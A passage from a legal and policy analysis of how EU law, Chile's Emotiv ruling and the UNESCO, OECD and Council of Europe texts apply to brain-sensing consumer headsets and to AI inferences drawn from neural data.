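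Opponents mostly accept that brain data need protection but dispute that this requires a new right. Belisario and colleagues compare the proposal to claiming that inventing new weapons changes the right to life. The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre told Spichak that calling for new rights implies that the existing ones do not apply, which gives companies "a kind of a free pass". She would test the existing rights in court first. Lara worries that public support for neurorights often comes with exaggerated claims about what the technology can do. Yuste called some of the criticism "poorly informed" and suggested that some critics may have industry funding, though the experts Spichak interviewed said they had no funding from neurotechnology companies.

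The Emotiv case mostly supports Alegre, because the Supreme Court could have reached its conclusions on consent and deletion under laws already in force. But the appeals court accepted a few clicks as consent under much the same laws, so existing rights were broad enough for a court to protect Girardi but did not require it to.

Chile's new constitutional wording is too general to make the outcome much more predictable. It does not specify whether a company may train a model on a customer's recordings, or what kind of consent the company would need. The judges also left open whether brain data are personal data and, if so, whether they are sensitive. Answering that question would have helped other customers most. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity (2024)*, a commentary on the case, is largely about it. An ordinary statute could settle both parts of the question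 in a sentence, and it would be easier to correct than a constitution if legislators got the definition wrong.

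## European Union rules applied to a brain-sensing headset

The Chilean judges left open whether brain recordings are personal data. Under European Union law, they clearly are whenever a company can link them to an individual. It is harder to decide whether they are also sensitive data, which largely determines whether a headset maker must ask customers before it trains an AI model on their recordings.

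The EU has no law specific to neural data. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) governs some products, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the recordings, and the AI Act governs some inferences. All three also bind foreign companies that sell to people in the EU.

### Intended purpose under the Medical Device Regulation

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), defines a medical device by its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in advertising. That purpose must be medical, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease.

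The definition also mentions investigating a physiological process, which is what EEG does. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its purpose is medical. The German company Brain Products had tried to stop a competitor, BioSemi, from selling an EEG recorder without medical certification. The case arose under an older directive, but the MDR takes the same approach.

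The example earbuds are not a medical device because their maker promises only better concentration. If the maker advertised that they detect ADHD, they would become one, and an independent certification body would have to assess them before sale. A maker can also imply a medical benefit without claiming one. The Centre for Future Generations describes a company that says its device prevents burnout and cites studies linking burnout prevention to lower rates of depression. The company never claims that the device treats depression, but customers may well believe it does.

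Annex XVI of the MDR extends the rules to six groups of products that have no medical purpose but work like medical devices and carry similar risks. One group is brain stimulation equipment whose currents or fields "penetrate the cranium to modify neuronal activity in the brain". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022) puts these stimulators in class III, the highest risk class. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) explains that their makers must reduce psychological risks and long-term changes in brain function as far as possible.

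Annex XVI does not cover headsets that only record brain activity, because they send no energy into the brain. It probably also excludes earbuds that play sounds to deepen sleep, since they act through the ears rather than with a current. Coverage therefore depends on the physical risk of the method, not on how sensitive the recorded data is.

The strict approach is controversial even for stimulators. Bublitz and colleagues report fierce criticism from neuroscientists, whose non-invasive research devices also fall into the highest risk class. The European Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* concerns a complaint about how the Commission prepared the change.

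### When brain recordings are health or biometric data

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, prohibits companies from processing special categories of data, including health data and some biometric data, unless an exception applies. For a headset maker, the realistic exception is the customer's explicit consent.

If the recordings were ordinary personal data, the maker of the example earbuds could calculate the focus score because its contract with the customer requires it. It could also argue that it has a legitimate interest in training AI models on the recordings, and a customer who disliked this would have to object. If the recordings are health data, neither argument is enough, and the maker needs explicit consent for both uses.

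The GDPR defines health data as personal data about physical or mental health that reveal something about the person's health status. Its preamble counts information about a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as health data, whatever the source, and EEG fits that description well. A company could argue that an hour of ordinary brain rhythms recorded at a desk reveals nothing about anyone's health.

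In 2015, under the previous law, the EU's data protection authorities advised that raw sensor data are health data if someone can use them to draw conclusions about a person's health or risk of illness. One hour of recording from the earbuds might not meet this definition, but years of nightly recordings very probably would, especially if the company combined them with the customer's age and sleep diary.

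The Court of Justice has also interpreted the special categories broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A headset maker therefore could not defend itself by pointing to its model's low accuracy, because a label that wrongly identifies a customer as epileptic is still health data.

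The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification, and gives them special protection only when a company processes them for that purpose. A headset that unlocks when it recognises its owner's brainwaves would meet this condition, but the example earbuds would not, even if a model could identify the wearer from the same signal. The narrow reading of Colorado's law leads to the same result.

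### Consent and purpose limits

Explicit consent requires a clear statement that the customer makes freely, for a specific purpose and after learning what it involves. The earbud maker could ask for it with an unticked box in the app labelled "I agree to the use of my brain recordings to train AI models", and ask separately for consent to calculate a focus score. The customer should still get her focus score if she refuses to contribute to training, because the score does not depend on that contribution. She must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it.

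Purpose limitation, a separate rule, requires a company to state its purposes when it collects data and prohibits later use for incompatible ones. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the old and new purposes, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the customer. Improving the focus score is closely related to the original purpose, but training a general brain model and licensing it to other companies is much less so.

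This rule also affects the company that sells a meditation device and analyzes customers' EEG for traits of ADHD. The Centre for Future Generations treats this practice as lawful under existing rules. Under the GDPR, it is lawful only if customers knew about the ADHD analysis and, if the recordings are health data, explicitly agreed to it.

Research is the main way around purpose limitation. The GDPR treats reusing data for scientific research, including privately funded research, as compatible with the original purpose if the company has suitable safeguards. But health data still need a separate exception, and the one for research depends on other EU or national laws. A maker that classified its AI training as research could therefore find it allowed in some countries but not in others.

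Recordings without names are still covered by the GDPR if the company can link them to its customers. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A headset maker might therefore pass coded EEG recordings to an AI developer that could use them without GDPR restrictions, but the maker would still have to tell customers who receives their data.

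The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to delete the model, much as the FTC has done in the United States.

### Data that a model infers

A focus score is clearly personal data in the EU, although in some US states it is uncertain whether the score counts as neural data. In a 2017 case about an Irish accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data because they are an assessment of him. By the same reasoning, a model's assessment of a customer's attention is her personal data, and she can ask for a copy of it or, in many cases, have it deleted.

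Her right to take data to a competitor is narrower. It covers data that she provided, which the authorities say includes readings from a wearable sensor but not the conclusions a company draws from them. She could export the waveform from the example earbuds, but perhaps not her focus scores.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. A headset maker could fall under this rule too if an insurer set premiums mainly by the stress scores the maker produced for its customers.

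It is less clear whether a conclusion about mood belongs to a special category. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority told Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data but still found several breaches of the GDPR. A headset maker could cite this case to argue that a mood score is ordinary data, though the argument would be weaker if the maker called the score "anxiety".

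### The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The definition depends mostly on what the system is used for, but also on where its data comes from. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, include software that infers emotions from how someone types but exclude software that infers them from the text. An app that guesses mood from typing rhythm therefore meets the EU definition, but it doesn't meet any US state's definition of neural data.

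Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has barred companies from selling or using AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even when people consent, because legislators wanted to protect those who find it hard to refuse. The Act's preamble also cites serious doubts about whether such systems work.

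The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses require a certified medical device. An employer may not monitor employees' general stress levels or look for burnout or depression, even if it says this is for their own good. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not count. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom if a lapse would be dangerous, as with heavy machinery or hazardous chemicals, but it may not use the results to assess performance. California's AB 1883 has a safety exception without any of these limits.

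The guidelines also distinguish voluntary from compulsory use. A student may use an emotion-recognition app to learn a language at home, but her school may not require her to use it. By analogy, an office worker may check her own stress on the example earbuds, but an employer that required staff to submit weekly stress scores would probably break the ban.

Another ban applies everywhere, including at home, and prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, sexuality, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical views. The Commission's examples include systems that are merely claimed to do this, so a regulator would not have to prove that a headset can detect sexual orientation.

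The table applies these rules to the earbuds on the Commission's interpretation.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A school measures pupils' attention | Banned |
| An office collects employees' stress scores | Banned |
| A factory measures anxiety among people working with dangerous chemicals | Allowed if strictly necessary for safety; high-risk |
| A haulage firm detects drivers' fatigue to prevent accidents | Not emotion recognition |
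| A customer checks her own mood at home | Allowed; the system is high-risk |
| A company infers a customer's religion | Banned |

### Disputes over EEG, attention and fatigue

The AI Act covers an emotion score from the earbuds only if EEG is biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require the data to allow unique identification. The Commission relies on this difference and lists EEG among behavioural biometrics, alongside gait and typing. That label is odd for brain activity, but EEG still fits the definition because it also covers physiological characteristics.

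The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission overlooked recital 14 of the Act, under which biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If a court followed that recital strictly, an emotion score would fall outside both the ban and the high-risk rules unless the signal could identify the wearer. A maker could then point out that the best identification results for consumer headsets come from small groups recorded on a single day.

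The Commission's interpretation seems better because many systems that infer emotions from a voice or a frown never identify anyone, so the strict interpretation would exempt much of what legislators evidently wanted to ban. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

Whether attention is an emotion is also disputed. The preamble's examples include happiness, anger and shame, and most psychologists would call attention a cognitive process. Yet the Commission's list of banned practices includes measuring the "interest and attention" of students, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a similar example. For workplaces, the guidelines mention boredom but not attention as such. An employer that collected focus scores would have an arguable but risky defence.

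The preamble lists fatigue and pain as physical states, so they fall outside the definition. This distinction is hard to apply to EEG because models may infer both low attention and drowsiness from the same slow rhythms. The Neurable One reports both focus and fatigue. If an employer could lawfully collect the fatigue score but not the focus score, a maker would have a good reason to call everything fatigue. The Commission warns against avoiding the ban by renaming an emotion as an attitude, and it could object to this relabelling too.

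The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the Act does not distinguish moods from emotions or explain what an intention is. The ban mentions only emotions, while the general definition includes intentions. Read literally, that definition might cover a wristband that detects the intention to move a finger. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the preamble excludes the mere detection of gestures.

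### High-risk duties and the Digital Omnibus

Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but classed as high-risk. The maker of such a system must assess its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and register the system in an EU database. No other EU rule clearly requires the maker of a wellness headset to say how accurate its mood score is.

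In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that these systems include smartwatches that detect feelings from data such as heart rate. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that they also include AI that infers patients' health status from EEG. An ADHD model for the example earbuds could therefore be high-risk even if the maker called it a wellness feature, though the Act mostly does not apply while the model is still in development.

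AI that produces a focus score is also high-risk if an employer uses it to monitor and evaluate workers, whether or not it infers emotions. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines exempt tools that support workers without pushing them to produce more, provided that only the worker sees the output.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

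| Rule | Main effect on headsets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Consent, purpose limits, access and deletion | 25 May 2018 |
| MDR | Medical device rules for products with a medical purpose | 26 May 2021 |
| AI Act bans | No emotion inference at work or in education, with exceptions; no inference of beliefs or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act transparency duties | Organisations must tell people that they are using emotion recognition on them | 2 August 2026 |
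| AI Act high-risk duties for stand-alone systems | Risk management, records and stated accuracy for emotion scores | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Similar duties for AI in certified medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Omnibus delayed only one of the transparency duties, the marking of AI-generated content, as AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* explains. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition applies now, but it binds the organisation that uses the system, not a customer who wears the earbuds at home for herself. The maker might count as that organisation because it runs the model on its own servers, but the Act does not settle this.

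The delay could last longer for existing products. A high-risk system on sale before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a mood-reading headset in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years by keeping its basic design, although frequent retraining might eventually count as a significant change.

### The European Group on Ethics on neuro-AI

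On 8 September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which gives the Commission independent advice, published a statement on AI and neurotechnology. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* argues that protecting individuals' data is too narrow an aim. The Group wants policymakers to look at the whole infrastructure, including devices, cloud services, models and business practices, through which companies collect and reuse brain recordings and build applications.

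The Group recommends that the EU define and strengthen protection for neural data and the inferences companies draw from them, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026). It also calls for responsible development of brain foundation models, protection against disproportionate control when someone uses such inferences in important decisions, and public bodies with enough expertise to supervise the field. It recommends a fitness check, a formal review of whether existing EU laws work together for these systems.

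The focus on infrastructure suits brain foundation models because one model can serve many products, and the harm may come from a company that had no dealings with the original customers. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but the Commission's 2025 guidance on them mainly covers models that generate language, images or video. Those duties would probably not apply to a model that predicts EEG.

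The Group's comparison of neuro-AI with large language models seems premature for consumer headsets, given how little current models extract from a few dry electrodes. In its statement, the Group concedes that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it asks for rules proportionate to both present and plausible future abilities. The statement is advisory, so the Commission need not act on it.

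### Whether wellness devices escape EU law

Bublitz and colleagues write that devices that merely read brain data are regulated only by general product safety and liability law. In *Why EU policy must catch up to the neurotechnology boom*, Mahieu writes that consumer devices enter the market with "virtually no regulatory oversight". She argues that the GDPR and the AI Act have blind spots because legislators did not design them for neurotechnology. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for additional safeguards for neural data and clear guidelines for devices sold directly to consumers.

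On the other side, Elizalde Carranza examines how the AI Act's bans on manipulation, crime prediction, emotion recognition and sensitive categorisation could apply to neurotechnology. Together with the GDPR, these bans cover much of what worries the critics. If Interaxon had trained its model on European customers' recordings without telling them, it would have found this very hard to justify under the GDPR, whichever category the recordings belonged to.

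Mahieu imagines headphones that detect when the wearer is mentally exhausted, and an advertisement that then prompts her to buy something on impulse. The AI Act's ban on manipulation probably would not apply, because it requires significant harm. The GDPR would still require a legal basis for passing data about her mental state to an advertiser, and explicit consent if it counts as health data, but she would have little protection if she had ticked a consent box.

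The critics are right about the quality of the scores, since a maker can sell a focus score in the EU today without showing that it measures focus. The high-risk duties will help with emotion scores from December 2027, but they may never cover fatigue scores or ordinary sleep reports. The law on data use is much stronger than the phrase "virtually no regulatory oversight" suggests. Its weakness is uncertainty about whether EEG is health data, which a small company can hardly resolve on its own. The Centre for Future Generations thinks compliance in the EU may be even more complex for consumer neurotechnology than for medical devices, and describes researchers who gave up on founding a sleep company partly for this reason.

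The Commission could bring recording headsets under the MDR by adding them to Annex XVI, unless Parliament or the member states objected. Makers would then have to demonstrate that their headsets perform as intended, a requirement that Smith notes in *Mind the Gap* already applies to the stimulators on the list. But the Commission would have to show that the headsets resemble a medical device in both characteristics and risks, which would be difficult for products that only record. Certification costs could also drive small firms out of the market, and the addition would not change the rules on training AI with customers' recordings.

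## The UNESCO and OECD principles on neurotechnology

EU law protects people in the EU, but a headset maker can store recordings from many countries on the same server. Two international organisations have adopted principles on neurotechnology that many countries could share. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles in December 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own in November 2025. The Council of Europe, a non-EU human rights organisation of 46 states, has been drafting guidelines on neural data. None of these texts is legally binding, so they protect headset owners only if lawmakers, regulators or companies choose to use them.

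### How UNESCO adopted its Recommendation

UNESCO began consulting on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2021. The French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany chaired the expert group that drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. The group drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and civil society, according to UNESCO's announcement, reproduced in Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*. Member states then negotiated the text and adopted it at a conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. It entered into force on 12 November 2025 (Smedley, 2025).

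The UNESCO recommendation's entry into force creates few obligations. Under UNESCO's constitution, governments must submit a new recommendation to their competent national authorities within a year and later report on what they have done about it. A government that reports doing nothing faces no penalty, and companies have no duties. The United States, where Neurable and Meta are based, has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

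### Data that can reveal a mental state

The Recommendation covers two types of data, according to a January 2026 guide by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions. The first is neural data, such as EEG, which reveal something about the structure, activity or function of the nervous system. The second is data collected without neurotechnology that can still be used to infer mental states, such as eye movements, skin conductance and variations in heart rate. UNESCO included the second type because it raises similar ethical and human rights issues.

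The Recommendation therefore covers the example earbuds and an app that estimates a user's mood from their pulse, whereas none of the four US state definitions of neural data covers the app. It probably also covers the EMG wristband, since the guide describes neurotechnology as anything that interacts with the nervous system. A focus score seems to reveal a mental state as directly as any data could, although the guide's list does not include it.

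The definition does not distinguish AI from other methods of analysis. If a model learns to detect anxiety from how people scroll, the Recommendation covers scrolling data without an amendment.

### What UNESCO asks governments to do

UNESCO advises governments to require an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares either type of data, except in life-threatening emergencies. Allowing a legal basis instead of an opt-in weakens this considerably, because a government could follow the advice and still let a company train AI models on customers' recordings without asking them, as long as national law provided another basis, such as the company's legitimate interest. Training in secret, as Interaxon did, would be harder to defend, because the Recommendation also includes a principle of transparency.

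UNESCO names smart earbuds with neural sensors among the products that should have simple, accessible opt-outs. For the example earbuds, this could mean a switch that turns off the electrodes while the music keeps playing. The Recommendation also calls for neurotechnology use to be proportionate and based on scientific evidence, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a summary by lawyers at Covington. A government that followed this principle would ask the maker to prove that its focus score measures focus. Neither the FDA's wellness policy nor EU law currently requires such proof.

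Some of the most specific proposals concern what a company does with an inference once it has one. Inside Privacy reports that governments should:

- prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, the software that chooses what a person sees next
- restrict the use of neural data for nudging people towards a choice
- prohibit the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep
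- adopt specific rules for neuromarketing, which uses brain measurements to design or target advertising.

The national commissions' guide only encourages governments to address the ethical questions these practices raise. It also mentions closed-loop environments, in which a device measures someone's state and changes what they see or hear in response. Muse headbands already work this way. A company with an advertising partner could use the same mechanism to play a brand's jingle whenever its model detected light sleep, when the customer could hardly object. The EU's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm, which would be difficult to show for a jingle. UNESCO's proposed ban has no such condition.

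Employers should consult workers and decide jointly with them before introducing neurotechnology. Each worker should be free to opt in, and to opt out at any time. Governments should stop employers from using the data for purposes that workers haven't agreed to, collecting it outside working hours, or sharing it without explicit approval. An employer that asked staff for weekly scores from their own earbuds would probably break the rule on working hours, because a weekly score would include evenings and weekends.

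Unlike California's and the EU's rules, UNESCO's relies on consent, so it would let an employer infer employees' emotions if they freely opted in. But it clearly covers attention, which may fall outside the EU ban.

For children, the Recommendation allows medical uses and other well-justified ones, such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. It says governments should not allow neurotechnology that merely optimises healthy children's performance. A parent who bought the example earbuds to help a healthy 14-year-old revise for exams would be doing what UNESCO wants governments to prevent, but the EU's ban on emotion recognition in education wouldn't apply to revision at home. UNESCO also wants specific rules against compulsive use of games controlled by brain signals, and an oversight body for neurotechnology in schools.

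### The OECD's 2019 Recommendation

The OECD says its text came out of a five-year project called "Neurotechnology and Society", which dealt with health-related applications. The text is meant to help governments and innovators. Alzheimer Europe's *OECD publishes report into the use of neurotechnology* lists the text's nine principles, which include assessing safety, strengthening oversight bodies, safeguarding "personal brain data and other information", and anticipating misuse.

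None of the nine principles is specifically about AI or inference. The Recommendation defines personal brain data as data about the functioning or structure of an identifiable person's brain, including information about physiology, health or mental states. The earbuds' EEG data fits this definition easily, and the focus score probably does too. A wristband's data on muscle activity in the arm fits much less well, and a mood estimate based on typing hardly fits at all.

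The OECD expects member governments to do their utmost to carry out its recommendations, but it cannot punish them if they don't. Its follow-up consists of advice and support, such as its 2024 *Neurotech toolkit*, which offers goals for putting the principles into practice.

### The OECD's 2026 paper on neurodata

In October 2026 the OECD published a paper on neurodata governance. Data protection officials and neurotechnology experts developed it together, according to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. The paper includes a study of 16 companies in six OECD countries, which generally sort their data into four categories: physiological data, non-physiological data, inferred data and ancillary data such as device metadata. Inferred data can include an AI model's conclusion about someone's emotions.

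The earbuds' waveform would be physiological data and the focus score would be inferred data. This distinction undermines one possible objection to rules on inferences, that companies cannot tell inferences apart from their other data. A company that already keeps scores in a separate category should be able to include them when a customer asks to see or delete her data.

Jared Genser, the Neurorights Foundation's general counsel, was most interested in which regulators the companies dealt with. The 16 companies reported contact with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. The sample is small, and contact with device regulators is to be expected because some of the companies develop medical products. The lack of contact with data protection authorities is more worrying. The FDA does not ask what companies do with recordings, so a company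 that deals only with the FDA can meet the agency's requirements without explaining how it uses them.

Most of the companies also wanted to know how the law classifies neurodata and how the rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fit together. The OECD analyst Christina Michelakaki added that AI systems that keep adapting face legal uncertainty of their own. The paper makes five broad recommendations to governments, including:

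- clarifying how the law classifies neurodata and which company is responsible when several handle the same data
- strengthening data infrastructure through common standards and secure ways of sharing
- improving international cooperation.

Better ways of sharing EEG recordings would help researchers who cannot collect thousands of hours of data themselves. They would also give developers of brain foundation models more training data, which could increase the risk of unexpected inferences unless the recordings came with limits on use. The OECD wants rules that promote both innovation and privacy, and it regards the recordings as a resource for research and business. The paper is policy analysis, so governments have made no legal or political commitment to it.

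### The Council of Europe's draft on inferences

The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) would interpret Convention 108, a binding data protection treaty from 1981. Countries outside Europe, including Argentina and Uruguay, have joined the treaty, but the United States and Canada have not. The February version of the guidelines is addressed to lawmakers, data protection authorities, and companies that develop or sell the technology.

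This draft deals with AI inference more directly than the UNESCO or OECD recommendations. It recommends that regulation cover the conclusions companies may draw from neural data, alone or combined with other data, particularly when they use AI. It lists four kinds of inference that may carry higher risks:

1. decoding what a person sees or means from brain activity
2. recognising emotions
3. predicting neurological or psychiatric conditions
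4. predicting intentions, preferences or future behaviour.

The drafters had not settled which companies would need additional safeguards. One version of the sentence covers processing "capable of" generating such inferences, but these words are in brackets because they were still under discussion. If they stay, the maker of the example earbuds would need the safeguards because its stored EEG could be used to look for epilepsy, even if it only ever calculated focus scores. If they are removed, the maker would not need the safeguards until it started looking for epilepsy. The choice matters most for companies that deliberately claim less than their data can show.

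The October version of the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) put all neural data in the treaty's specially protected category. By February, the draft placed neural data there only "in many cases", depending on what the data could reveal. The February wording is close to the EU's position on health data and leaves headset makers with the same uncertainty.

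The Council of Europe would also extend stronger protection to some "mental information", which includes thoughts, emotions and memories inferred from behaviour, questionnaires or ordinary wearable sensors. Developers would have to assess how likely their systems are to produce sensitive inferences. If a system can decode or predict mental content, they should strictly limit its purposes, restrict access and arrange independent oversight. The draft also suggests that governments consider allowing neural data processing only on the device or in another closed environment, which would make it much harder for the earbud maker to train models on its customers' recordings.

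In June 2026, the treaty's committee discussed a newer draft of the guidelines and asked for another revision, which it planned to adopt at its meeting on 18 to 20 November, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). The February wording may have changed since, and adoption is unconfirmed. The guidelines mainly interpret Convention 108+, an updated treaty that was not yet in force. By June, 34 of the 38 countries needed had ratified it.

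| Text | Status | Addressed to | On AI inference | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2025 | Adopted, not binding | Mainly governments; also companies and researchers | Covers all data that can reveal mental states; proposes bans on some uses | Governments must report on what they did, but nobody faces a penalty |
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | Adopted, not binding | Governments and innovators | No specific principle | Pressure from other members at most |
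| OECD paper, 2026 | Policy analysis | Governments | Describes inferred data as a separate category; seeks clearer classification | Nothing |
| Council of Europe guidelines | Draft as of June 2026 | Lawmakers, data protection authorities, companies | February draft lists four riskier kinds of inference | No penalty, but authorities could use adopted guidelines to interpret binding law |

### Whether non-binding principles change anything

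Nova Policy Network's *Operationalizing the OECD Guidelines for Responsible Neurotechnology* warns that without national action the OECD text could become "an ethical high-water mark with no tangible effect". The case of Interaxon's Muse headset supports this warning. Canada, Interaxon's home country, and the United States, a large market for headsets, are both OECD members. The OECD had asked for safeguards for personal brain data more than five years before Interaxon advertised its AI platform, yet the company did not explicitly tell customers about the AI training. Emotiv promised an opt-in for AI training a year after UNESCO adopted its principles, but only once journalists had investigated the industry.

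Lawmakers don't appear to have relied on the OECD text either. Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut all based their definitions on measurements of the nervous system rather than on the OECD's "personal brain data", but the definitions differ.

So far, the clearest use of the principles has been in other voluntary documents. France's research ministry based a national charter on the OECD principles in 2022. In its 2025 charter, the European Brain Council cites the OECD Recommendation as the first international standard in the field and refers to UNESCO's forthcoming one. Such charters may influence companies that want a good reputation, but customers cannot enforce them.

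UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further in an August 2026 report on neurotechnology in justice systems. He asked states to give neural data the highest level of legal protection and to ban compulsory brain-based lie detection, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). He also warned that state authorities may obtain data from consumer devices or use it as evidence. His report does not bind governments either.

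Defenders answer that such texts can shape binding law later. Inside Privacy suggests that UNESCO's principles could become a starting point for legislation, or help a regulator argue a case under an existing law such as the GDPR. It also says that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act, but the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its text, so UNESCO could only have influenced later changes. The OECD's non-binding AI principles are a better precedent, because EU legislators took the Act's definition of an AI system from them almost word for word. The OECD's wording therefore helps determine which products the Act covers.

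Courts could also use these principles. In a report on a November 2025 workshop, the Council of Europe describes the European Convention on Human Rights as a "living instrument", which means judges can apply its old rights to new technology. A judge deciding whether the right to private life covers a stress score could cite UNESCO's Recommendation as evidence of what governments now agree on. Chile's judges could cite a constitutional provision on brain activity, but most countries have no such provision.

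The AI Act precedent suggests that a non-binding text has the most influence when it offers a usable definition while legislators are still writing the law. UNESCO's timing is good. LaCasse reports that several US states are considering neural data bills and that Britain's Information Commission plans to consult on privacy guidance for neurodata in early 2027. It is less clear that UNESCO's definition is usable.

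### Whether UNESCO's definition is too wide

Almost any record of human behaviour can be used to infer a mental state to some extent. A shop can guess impatience from a customer's clicks, and a bank can guess stress from late-night transfers. If a legislature copied UNESCO's definition into a law that required opt-in consent, the shop and the bank might need consent to keep ordinary records, even if they never tried to infer anyone's mood. Companies would probably add more consent boxes, and customers would read the one about their brain recordings less carefully.

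One defence of UNESCO's broad definition is that a narrow one would have missed real risks. An employer that guesses stress from heart rate can treat an employee just as unfairly as one that uses EEG. Lawmakers could keep the broad coverage and apply the strictest duties only to companies that infer mental states. A weaker defence is that the breadth does little harm because the Recommendation is not binding and governments can narrow the definition. If every country has to do this for itself, the results may differ as much as the four US definitions do, which would weaken the claim that UNESCO's main contribution is a definition for later laws to share.

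International bodies also disagree about whether brain recordings always need special protection. Genser told LaCasse that the UN is converging on treating neural data, and inferences from them, as sensitive from the start. Guterres's report fits that description for neural data. The OECD doesn't, because Michelakaki argues that one approach is unlikely to work for all neurodata and that rules should depend on context, purpose and risk. The Council of Europe's drafters moved in the same direction between October and February.

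Genser's approach is simpler for customers and accounts for what a better model might find in old recordings. The OECD's approach places fewer demands on harmless products, but someone has to judge the risk, and at first that will usually be the company. The maker of the example earbuds would probably call an hour of EEG recorded at a desk low-risk, and a customer could not easily check that judgment.

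## Proposals to regulate the inference instead of the signal

UNESCO wants governments to protect all data that can reveal a mental state, but its Recommendation doesn't explain how a law could do this without covering almost every record of human behaviour. Several recent proposals would apply when someone uses data to infer a mental state, whereas most neural data laws apply according to the data's source.

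### One mental state, several signals

An employer could estimate a worker's attention from the example earbuds, a camera that tracks her gaze, or the rhythm of her typing. A bad score from any of the three could keep her from being promoted, but a neural data law would cover at most the earbuds.

In *Beyond neural data*, Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024) proposed a broader category than neural data, "cognitive biometrics", which includes EEG, heart rate and eye movements if they can be used to infer a mental state. They read the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, fitness wearables and virtual or augmented reality headsets. All the brain-computer interface and fitness companies collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances, and six of the 17 reserved the right to use personal data for marketing.

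A neural data law can also cover too much. If a wristband only turns finger movements into clicks, nobody learns anything about the wearer's mind, but its recordings probably still count as neural data under California law. The World Economic Forum (2025) warns that regulating only neural data could stifle innovation and still leave loopholes.

Inferences from ordinary data, like those from EEG, are often weak. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites a study in which language models estimated people's personality traits from their old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own answers, so they accounted for roughly 8% of the differences between people (0.29 squared is about 0.08). Another study used data that smartphones collect in the background to predict changes in the severity of individuals' depression. Neither result shows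 that posts or phones reveal as much as EEG does, but an employer can still reject or dismiss someone because of a weak score.

### Horiuchi's trigger and tiers

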